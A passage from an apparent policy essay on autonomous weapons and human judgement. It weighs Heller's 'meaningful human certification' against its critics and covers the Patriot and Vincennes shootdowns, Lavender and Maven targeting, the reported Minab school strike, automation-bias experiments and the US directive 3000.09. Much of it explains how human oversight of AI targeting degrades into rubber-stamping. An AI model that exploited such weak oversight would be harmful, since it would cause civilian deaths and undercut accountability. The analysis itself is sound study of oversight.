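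He therefore thinks the timing of a decision matters a great deal. Slow, conscious thinking is "essentially impossible" in combat, so a person supervising a weapon during a battle will probably decide as badly as a soldier. The people who program and activate the weapon decide earlier, when they are rested and safe from attack and have time to check.

Heller wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Certification has two parts, and people complete both before the weapon attacks anything:

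- They select a lawful target, group of targets or general class of target.
- They make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers could.

Once a weapon has passed, Heller sees no need for a person to control its individual attacks. He even thinks the legal duty of constant care would require a state to use the weapon if that would reduce civilian casualties.

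Heller's claim about combat is too strong. It fits the first seconds of a close ambush, but much of combat consists of watching and waiting. In one of his own examples, British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War spotted a German enjoying the spring weather in full view. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him away instead. And the people who activate weapons are not always calm. A ship's captain may switch an air-defence system to automatic while missiles are coming towards her.

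Even with two years to consider ambushes in general, the robot's engineers knew nothing about this one. Armies also already certify soldiers, with mixed results. Ortega could have passed the Army's 2008 shooting test, and certifying a weapon would be no more useful if its test also rewarded only shooting.

### The 2025 symposium

In 2025 the *Harvard National Security Journal* published two replies to Heller and his answer. Schwarz and Renic, a political theorist and an ethicist who are both members of ICRAC, deny that programming a weapon amounts to deciding to kill someone. They reject the comparison with the old torpedo because the weapons that worry them use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters. They accept that soldiers are flawed, but states wrote the law of war with flawed humans in mind. They think that judging people and machines by the same measure of effectiveness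 treats war as an engineering problem.

Schwarz and Renic also turn Heller's complaint around, accusing him of comparing real soldiers with an imaginary machine. He had cited a Chinese company's software that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 per cent accuracy, and a scanner that could detect weapons with "nearly 95% certainty". They point out that both figures came from the companies. The second was in a promotional video for a product that scans for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

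In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025), an international lawyer at the Asser Institute, objects to treating humans and machines as competitors. She says many states plan to combine people with AI rather than replace them, so a mistaken strike will often have both human and technical causes. If a programmer chooses the data, the software proposes a target and an officer accepts it, it is hard to say whose accuracy should be measured. She also asks how a comparison is possible without good statistics on human targeting errors.

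Heller answered that some states, such as Ukraine, will use autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers. He stressed that his standard is relative, so a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would there. He expects some autonomous weapons to outperform soldiers soon in the air and at sea, but thinks that in dense cities this may take decades or never happen. He promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if autonomous weapons can't do better than people.

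He also pressed his critics on whether they would still object if an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians. Those who would are objecting on principle, and have to explain why the principle is worth the extra deaths. The others object only to how machines perform, and may have to drop that objection as machines improve. Each supposed difference between Mills and the robot can also be classed as a matter of principle or of performance.

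### The freedom to hold fire

When George Orwell was fighting in the Spanish Civil War, an enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and that the man was a hundred yards away, but said the trousers were part of the reason too. He had come to Spain to shoot "Fascists", and this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". The philosopher Michael Walzer retold the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, along with others about soldiers who spared an enemy they could lawfully have killed.

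The international lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky use the story to argue against autonomous weapons. They grant for the sake of argument that machines may follow the law better than people, but fear that such weapons could attack every lawful target all the time, whereas people often don't kill when the law allows it. They quote the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who wrote in 2018 that killer robots lack a central part of human agency, the ability not to shoot, and so can't put down a gun out of pity for "the poor sod" in front of them.

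Shany and Shereshevsky value the fact that the outcome stays open until the last moment, so that the soldier remains partly the author of his own life and his target can still hope to be spared. Their own argument does not depend on pity, because a soldier might also spare his target out of principle or on a whim.

Heller is much less impressed by mercy. At Anzio, the soldiers' sergeant complained that the German's friends would now find out where the British trenches were. A spared enemy may also later kill someone. Mercy can't prevent mistakes either, which caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to one estimate Heller cites. And a soldier who is free to spare a lawful target is also free to murder a civilian.

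He adds that mercy must be rare, because nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill when the law allows it. But that figure, like Grossman's, is a firing rate from Vietnam, and it doesn't measure how often soldiers spare someone. Orwell spared one man in Spain but would still have counted among the 90 per cent, because he shot at others.

Orwell was in no immediate danger and had time to look, whereas Mills is a few metres from people who are shooting at her. She would stop for raised hands, because she has practised that, but she would probably shoot a gunman whose trousers were falling down. Her response in the first second is no more merciful than the robot's. A minute later, she may let a gunman run away even though she could lawfully kill him. The freedom to refrain matters mostly before and after a trained response, but an autonomous weapon lacks it for the whole mission.

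Engineers could build some restraint into autonomous weapons. A weapon programmed not to shoot anyone with empty hands would have spared the man Orwell chose not to shoot. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument from the law's permissive structure. They are less sure that it would weaken their argument about choice, because the restraint would itself be programmed.

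The target's hope is a weak basis for that argument. A robot that spared one lawful target in fifty at random would give everyone it aimed at some reason to hope, yet hardly anyone would call it humane. The argument must depend on a person choosing to spare the target. That is a requirement of principle, which greater accuracy can't satisfy. But Shany and Shereshevsky accept that it could be outweighed if autonomous weapons greatly reduced harm and suffering.

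### Understanding what killing is

According to Schwarz and Renic, a soldier who fires at a hillside without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill. They think she is doing more than executing a rule, "no matter how routinized and mechanized warfighting becomes". A machine has no conception of the value of a life or the horror of a violent death.

Heller replies that very few soldiers think about the meaning of killing during a firefight, because most are trying to survive. He also asks why killing should be less violent when the killer understands what it means.

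When Mills fires, she understands what killing is without thinking about it, much as she knows her mother's name. That understanding affects what she does at other times. It may have led her to take the exercises in holding fire more seriously, and it may lead her to bandage a wounded gunman once the shooting stops. If it doesn't change the shot itself, the objection to the robot has to be that killing is too serious to leave to something that can't understand it.

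Many people hold that principle, but it doesn't clearly separate Mills from the robot, because the commander who brought the robot also understands killing. Schwarz and Renic would reply that the commander, like the programmers, doesn't make "the in-the-moment decision to kill". But a soldier who fires before she can think hardly makes that decision either. They could say that she is at least present and sees the man fall. But a bomber crew at 25,000 feet sees nobody fall, as Heller points out, and people seldom demand a ban on bombers for that reason.

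Understanding has a more practical use when a commander gives an unlawful order, because people who know what a massacre is will sometimes refuse to take part in one. Heller thinks engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it classified as a civilian, whatever its commander ordered. He also thinks soldiers obey unlawful orders far more often than they disobey them.

But a government that planned a massacre could leave out the rule. With soldiers, it would have to find many people willing to shoot, while with robots it might need only a few technicians. This worry has little to do with trained responses, since soldiers ordered to kill villagers usually have time to think. It also grows as the weapons become more capable, because they need even fewer people to operate them.

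### Noticing what nobody planned for

Schwarz and Renic warn that autonomous weapons will be brittle, meaning small changes in conditions can cause large errors. Bad weather, camouflage or a slight mismatch between the training data and what the sensor detects may be enough. Violent behaviour is also hard for software to recognise, because people perform the same action in many ways and different actions can look alike.

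Heller replies that soldiers can't train for every situation either, and that machines can train for more of them because they don't need to eat, sleep or visit their families. Machine training also doesn't have to reproduce the fear of death, which no army can safely reproduce when training soldiers.

More exercises help mainly with situations that resemble them, so they are less useful for situations nobody foresaw. Mills can also draw on her life before the army. She has seen toddlers, weddings and people on crutches, and she may recognise them in an ambush even if no instructor mentioned them. Older recognition software could use only the categories its makers had given it. Newer AI models learn from enormous general collections of images and text, so they can identify weddings and crutches too. That narrows the gap between software and Mills, but it doesn't show how well a small weapon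 would recognise what it sees through a dirty lens, with an enemy trying to deceive it.

Mills's advantage is smallest during the trained response itself, because she may fire before she has seen anything odd, and fear can stop her from looking. Her advantage grows over the next few seconds, when she has a chance to realise that the people running out of a doorway are wedding guests. This advantage depends entirely on performance, so if a weapon dealt with surprises better than soldiers do, the chance of a surprise would be a reason to use it.

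### Somebody to hold responsible

Human Rights Watch and others fear an accountability gap because a court can try Mills for murder but can't try the robot.

Heller replies that soldiers leave the same gap. He imagines children who sneak up on a soldier and playfully jab toy guns into his back. The soldier spins round and kills them before he realises what is happening. Heller thinks the soldier is not guilty, because the act was involuntary. The Australian judges who considered quick responses to a threat might well have called it voluntary, but the soldier would still lack the knowledge that a war crime requires. Either way nobody is guilty, just as when a weapon fails in a way that nobody foresaw. On Heller's view, the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they cause more such deaths than soldiers do.

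He also argues that involving many people can make it easier to find a culprit. Suppose a weapon mistakes police officers for soldiers and kills them. The person who activated it didn't know that it confused the uniforms, but the programmer did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That may be optimistic, because the Rome Statute requires a person who aids a crime to act for the purpose of facilitating it.

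Bo thinks the existing gap in responsibility does not justify accepting another. In her view, calling a strike a mistake often hides failures that many people share. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how a targeting specialist can blame the commander for wanting a low estimate of casualties, while the commander blames the intelligence. AI gives everyone something else to blame, and it can also cause the wrong person to be blamed. In some aviation cases, responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

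The prospect of a trial can't influence a shot that a soldier fires before she thinks. It may make her train more carefully beforehand, and afterwards she can explain herself, apologise or go to prison. A machine can do none of this, however well it performs, so the two differ in principle. But whether a person answers for the machine depends on whether a state names that person, gives them enough information and power to prevent mistakes, and keeps records. Heller notes that an autonomous weapon's digital logs could help investigators, who seldom have anything comparable for a soldier's rifle.

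### Errors copied across many machines

Suppose a thousand soldiers each meet a different man on crutches, and each soldier has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking a crutch for a rifle and shooting him. If their errors are independent, about 20 men will die, and almost certainly fewer than 40.

Now suppose that a thousand robots all run the same program, which has a 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes it treat every crutch as a rifle. The expected number of deaths is again 20, but this time either nobody dies or all thousand men do.

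The robots perform as well as the soldiers if we count only average errors. An army would still have good reason to prefer the soldiers, because a single disaster on that scale could destroy a community or widen a war. Heller's test, that a weapon must do at least as well as soldiers, therefore needs to cover how errors cluster as well as how often they happen. Certification can make the clustering worse, since one wrong certificate covers every copy of the weapon.

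The example exaggerates the contrast. Soldiers who trained on the same range share some bad habits, and a hundred men with Ortega's training might all shoot someone who was surrendering. Robots with the same software would see the crutches from different angles, so some might not fire. Another advantage of copying is that engineers who found the flaw could correct every robot in a day, while retraining a battalion might take months.

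But someone has to notice the flaw first. Bo worries about the speed and scale of targeting with AI, and quotes the lawyer Rebecca Crootof's warning that errors "compound each other, sometimes leading to cascading failures". An enemy can also exploit copying, because a trick that works on one robot will probably work on the rest.

Soldiers vary more than identical robots do, and this difference, unlike the freedom to refrain, is clearest during the trained response. Two soldiers who have done the same drills still react a little differently to the same muzzle flash. One may see a child sooner and shout to the other. Identical robots are more likely to make the same error at the same moment. How much this matters depends on how well the weapons perform and how an army uses them. The army could deploy only a few copies at first, run different software on different units, and have a person watching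 who can stop them all after the first mistake. That person would not have to deliberate about each shot, but certifying the weapons in advance could not replace her.

### Testing soldiers and machines on the same tasks

In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Trabucco and Heller proposed a method for finding out whether machines or soldiers follow the law better. For each rule, researchers would list the mental tasks it requires and measure how well soldiers and machines do them now. They would then estimate how much each could improve and identify the situations in which each would do better.

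In one of their examples, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. A soldier or a weapon has to get four things right:

- The women are wearing ordinary clothes and not uniforms.
- Nothing they wear is the distinctive sign of an armed group.
- They are cutting grass and not, say, digging trenches.
- They are holding sickles and not rifles.

Small error rates add up over a list of four items. Someone who gets each item right 98 per cent of the time will get all four right only about 92 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent.

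Trabucco and Heller suspect that machines will eventually do better at this. As evidence of human error, they note that friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed in the 1991 Gulf War, and that misidentification caused nearly half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

Neither figure is an error rate, however. The Iraqi army destroyed very few American vehicles, so friendly fire made up a large share of a small total. To calculate how often crews made this mistake, researchers would also need to know how often crews saw a friendly vehicle and held their fire. Heller answers Bo's demand for a human benchmark partly with statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. But those statistics measure how often soldiers hit what they aim at, not how often they wrongly aim at people like the women with the sickles.

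A single accuracy figure for a machine can mislead just as badly. Suppose 10,000 people pass a sensor, 100 of them armed, and the sensor classifies both armed and unarmed people correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will detect 95 of the armed people and wrongly flag 495 unarmed ones, so about five in every six people it flags will be unarmed. Bo adds that states have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful, and that a rate measured on one set of data may not hold in the next war.

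AI has improved rapidly since the companies published the figures that Heller cited, so current systems would probably score higher on the same tests. But higher scores on photographs of consumer goods would still reveal little about the women in the field. Armies could learn more by putting soldiers and weapons through the same simulated streets, with the same armed and unarmed figures, and recording whom each shot. Some newer tests already do this, but only with soldiers.

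## What if the trained response is to approve what a machine suggests?

Suppose Mills, who would have held her fire for the child, leaves the infantry for a targeting cell, the headquarters office that chooses what to strike. Software searches satellite images and intercepted calls and shows her suggested targets one at a time, each with a map, a label and two buttons. After a few weeks she presses "accept" as smoothly as she once raised her rifle.

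Mills's response in the ambush and her approval in the cell are both trained responses to a cue, but in the cell the cue comes from the machine. In the ambush she saw the muzzle flashes herself, and she would have seen the child too. On the screen she sees only the software's output. If a building labelled as a barracks became a school last year and nobody updated the database, her screen looks the same and she still presses the button. Her approval fails the tracking condition, although she is as careful as she was on patrol.

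If Mills is wrong, she may never find out. A soldier at close range usually sees whom she has shot, but a missile lands hundreds of miles from Mills's desk, and she may learn only that it hit the right building. Kahneman and Klein trusted practised intuition only where cues are reliable and feedback is quick. Mills may have neither, so although practice will make her faster, it may not make her judgement better.

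### Patriot crews in 2003

Air defence crews have worked like this for decades. The American Patriot system tracks objects in the air, classifies them and shows them to its operators as symbols. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the US Army came to rely on the automatic mode of its Patriot missile system. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, has worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are easier to confuse. But after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army trusted the automatic mode,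 cut operators' training and staffed crews with less experienced people. Hawley had warned against this course in a 1992 working paper.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer an electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes the British Ministry of Defence's finding that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

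Commanders then decided to require a second look before anything fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not shoot until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire wanted the batteries only to prepare, and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In automatic mode, however, readying a launcher had the same effect as an order to fire. With no missile there to hit, the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18, and the pilot was killed.

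The second look was the kind of safeguard many people want for autonomous weapons, since nothing could fire until a person acted. It failed because the officer did not know or had forgotten what his order would do. More time to think about the target would not have helped him unless he had also thought about which mode the launchers were in.

An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because in both incidents the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board itself criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews had qualified by carrying out procedures correctly, and few had stayed in the job long enough to become experts. Hawley concluded that people trained this way are brittle in the same sense as the software, because they handle expected situations but fail in unusual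 ones. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

The Patriot crews had practised responding to a classification that the Army already knew was unreliable, and they had little else to go on. Infantry soldiers also learn battle drills by rote, but they respond to muzzle flashes at close range, which are a much more reliable cue.

### The USS *Vincennes*

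On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The data from the ship's combat system were correct, but the crew misread them.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military jets also used. The plane appeared on radar at 10:47, and by 10:51 the captain had decided to fire. His crew had told him that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking jet might, although the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing. Aegis had also automatically given the plane a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this, and the officer who should have checked the plane's altitude did not do so. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had the same radar data but held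 his fire because the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

The mistake resembles that of the anxious police officers who shot surrendering suspects. An Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship the year before, and the crew of the *Vincennes* were expecting an attack. Some analysts call this under-trust, meaning the operators ignored good information from the machine. Bode and Watts put more weight on how hard the system was to use under stress, partly because of how it displayed information. Neither reading implies that Aegis would have done better alone, since it could not determine what type of aircraft it was tracking and the crew had to identify it.

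Telling operators to be more sceptical of their screens would therefore have been good advice for the Patriot crews but bad advice for the crew of the *Vincennes*. Operators need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong.

### What air defence did to human control

Bode and Watts examined 28 air defence systems and studied several shootdowns closely. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from controlling weapons to supervising them, which left people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Operators have nothing to do for most of a shift, then have seconds to grasp a situation they have not been following and overrule a process they may not understand. An American general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

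One of their cases is the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in January 2020. According to an Iranian commander, warnings had gone out that cruise missiles were coming. The operator could not reach his superiors for authorisation, and he had about ten seconds to interpret what was on his radar.

Bode and Watts think states have come to accept this kind of control as adequate without openly deciding that it is. They say that for control to be meaningful, an operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it goes wrong, understand the situation, and be able to question the system's output. They also list too little time for deliberation as one of the main problems.

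They chose cases that had ended in disaster, so their study can't show how often operators notice a bad classification and stop it. It also supports their demand for understanding better than their demand for time, since the captain of the *Sides* had no more time to think than the captain of the *Vincennes*. Even a well-informed person may be too slow to respond to a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which is why Hawley still supports highly automated defences against such attacks.

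### Twenty seconds a target, eighty targets an hour

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on an Israeli system called Lavender. Six intelligence officers told him that it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target early in the war. The officers said the main check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women fighters. They also said the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten.

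The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently.

Mills had about one second in the ambush, but she could see whether the man in front of her was holding a rifle. If the officers' account is accurate, the officer had 20 seconds and used them to check that the target was male, which hardly bore on whether he was a fighter. That check would have caught a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male schoolteacher who had the same name as a militant.

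The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps officers plan strikes. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that one US Army targeting officer described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." He thought he could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, he would have 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

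The figure is one officer's estimate, and a target he approves may still go through other checks before a strike. But an operator working at that speed has little time to correct a machine that is often wrong. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling below 30 per cent in bad conditions such as poor weather. At 60 per cent, an operator who saw 80 suggestions an hour would have to reject 32 of them. The software has probably improved since then, which would reduce errors but might also make operators less inclined to look for them.

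### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while KEYT cites Iranian state media's higher count of 168 children and 14 adults. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours using Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said they had used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

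O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. Its investigators sent their conclusions to US Central Command in April, and an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more study. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Public knowledge of the causes therefore comes from people who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously.

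The first of these accounts blamed people. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, wrote that the site had probably been on a list of targets that analysts had built up over decades. It was a Revolutionary Guard compound, and part of it had become a school with new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the day or two before the strike, but they had little reason to doubt the list unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

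Later reports described more failures and attributed a larger role to the software. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed CNN's finding that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own targeting platform to re-check old intelligence. The military also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported the Pentagon inquiry's finding that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence contributed to the strike. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's reporting, lists excessive use of Maven among several contributing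 causes, although its headline calls Palantir's AI the origin of the strike.

These accounts could all be largely true. Analysts may have left an old entry on the list, and Maven may have moved it too quickly for anyone to check before it reached the people who approved it. But until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether a reviewer trusted Maven's output too much or Maven only passed on a bad record.

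On either version, Minab is a difficult case for the view that control depends on time to deliberate. The reviewers apparently had a day or more, though two days is not long if the same people must also check hundreds of other targets. But they lacked other information to check the old record against, and an internet search would have turned up the school. Lawfare similarly concluded in 2026 that the problem was the military's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it.

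### Experiments on automation bias

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a classic experiment on automation bias. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always accurate. Half of the students also had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention, and it was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, while those with only the gauges responded 97 per cent of the time. When the aid told students to do something the gauges contradicted, they did it about 65 per cent of the time.

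Mosier and her colleagues had found much the same with airline pilots in a simulator. A computer reported an engine fire, though the other instruments showed no sign of one. Every pilot who got the warning shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there.

In a 2024 study of decisions to kill, Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 500 people. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial photographs marked as enemy or ally. They then saw one of the photographs again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire a missile at the target. A robot or computer then gave random advice. People changed their minds in well over half of the cases where the advice contradicted their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. They were working from a fading memory, so it made some sense to take advice.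 But like Mills, they had no way to check the advice and no feedback that would have revealed bad advice.

How readily people defer to a machine seems to depend partly on what they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and whether the system was well tested also made a difference. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the pattern across levels of knowledge may be a better guide to soldiers' behaviour than the size of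 the effect. That pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more biased than no course.

Professional training does not remove the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate mistakes into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the others, although everyone was free to ignore the chatbot and look things up.

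### What a human check adds

A defender of automation could answer that following a good machine is usually sensible. As an invented example, suppose software suggests 1,000 targets, of which 950 are lawful. One operator checks each target against other sources and correctly judges 90% of the lawful targets and 90% of the unlawful ones. The table compares her with an operator who accepts every suggestion and one who checks only the record the software used.

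| Operator | Unlawful targets approved | Lawful targets rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Checks other sources | 5 | 95 | 90% |
| Checks the same record as the software | 50 | 0 | 95% |

The operator who checks other sources makes more mistakes but prevents nine-tenths of the unlawful strikes. An army that scored its operators on accuracy or speed would rate her the worst of the three and might train her to stop checking. Certifying a weapon by its overall accuracy has the same problem. The operator in the last row may deliberate slowly and conscientiously over every target, but she prevents no unlawful strikes, because whatever misled the software also misleads her. The reviewers of the Minab target may have been in the same position.

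### Moral deskilling

Mills at least brought some judgement with her to the targeting cell. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that people may lose such judgement when machines take over the work that exercises it. She made the argument about military robots in 2013 and more generally in 2015. She calls this loss moral deskilling, by analogy with the craft skills that disappeared when factories no longer needed them.

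Vallor's argument starts from Aristotle's idea that people acquire practical wisdom by practice. Soldiers learn when to hold back by facing situations that call for it, acting, and living with the results. If software does most of the discriminating, they face fewer of these situations. Their judgement weakens, or never forms, and they become less fit to supervise the software, which gives their superiors a reason to rely on it more. Vallor does not think this is inevitable, because machines could also take over routine work and leave people more time for hard cases.

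The best recent evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The study covered 1,443 patients, but the researchers did not assign them at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. Hawley reports a similar loss of basic skill among air defence operators and among pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls.

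Spotting a growth is a perceptual skill, like spotting a rifle. Vallor is mainly concerned with the ability to know when an attack would be wrong, and nobody seems to have measured whether that ability decays. Soldiers may never have had much practice in weighing civilian harm against military advantage, in which case they have less skill to lose by relying on machines. The worry is more convincing for Mills's successors, who may start at a screen without ever having aimed a rifle at anyone.

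### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

More time helps if people spend it thinking about the question before they adopt the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people who got AI advice on a nutrition task. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to decide before they saw it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective versions least, so officers in a hurry would probably want to switch them off.

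Operators need independent information to check a machine's output against, but Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges and often ignored them. How the machine presents its output may matter as much. In 1990 Julie Crocoll and Bruce Coury compared aids for an aircraft identification task. Some aids identified the aircraft, some recommended what to do about it, and some did both. When the aid was wrong, performance suffered least among people who had received only the identification. A targeting system could likewise show Mills a new photograph beside an old one before it offered a label. Software can also supply independent information, and The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public maps.

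Adding a second person is a popular safeguard, but the evidence for it is weak. Skitka and her colleagues found in 2000 that pairs of students made as many errors with an automated aid as students working alone. Telling students beforehand that they would have to account for their accuracy did reduce errors.

The targeting cell most obviously lacks feedback. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. At present, a reviewer may not even be able to identify which tool was at fault. According to Airwars, when the military was asked about a death in the American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, it said it could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without such records, an operator can serve for years and learn little about her errors,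 like the experienced naval officers whom Perrin found to be as biased as trainees.

Real errors are too rare, and come to light too late, to teach people much. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent of the time when only one in a hundred did. Wolfe later found that short bursts of practice with many items to find and full feedback reduced the misses, partly by making people readier to say they had seen something. For Mills, being readier to report an error would mean rejecting more good targets as well as more bad ones.

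Planting errors is a way to supply that practice. Airport scanners already insert pictures of imaginary weapons into images of real luggage. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but some people still followed it when it was wrong. The Army has put incidents like those of 2003 into Patriot training, but Hawley found that crews still made the same kinds of mistake when a test departed from the script. A targeting cell could put false suggestions among the real ones if it cancelled them before anyone launched a weapon. The false suggestions would have to vary, because if every one were a school with a playground, Mills would learn to look for playgrounds rather than to check each suggestion.

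## What standard of human judgement should AI weapons policy set?

Mills's commander could plant false suggestions among the real ones and record every error Mills makes, and still not know whether her approvals met official policy. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, the UN expert group's text and the Red Cross's proposals all call for human judgement. They differ over who must exercise it and when, and their main requirements don't mention deliberation.

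### The American directive

The 2023 edition of US Department of Defense directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, lists this wording as one of three policy formulations in use among Australia's allies.

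The rule governs design, so engineers can comply by leaving room for judgement even if nobody uses it. The directive also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Taking care sometimes involves deliberating, but a driver who brakes for a cyclist without deliberating has also taken care.

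In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that no single level of judgement suits every situation. It wanted people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but did not think they needed to control it manually. A commander could therefore exercise the required judgement an hour before launch. The Pentagon requires a senior review of autonomous weapons, but exempts some supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

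The 2023 wording may not last, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security pointed out that some American weapons are semi-autonomous only because of policy. The Pentagon could stop requiring human approval for those weapons without changing the hardware.

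AI companies may also have less say in how their models are used. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January the defence secretary ordered a policy requiring them to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If contracts no longer prohibit a model's use in fully autonomous weapons, limits on that use will depend more on the directive.

### The UN text

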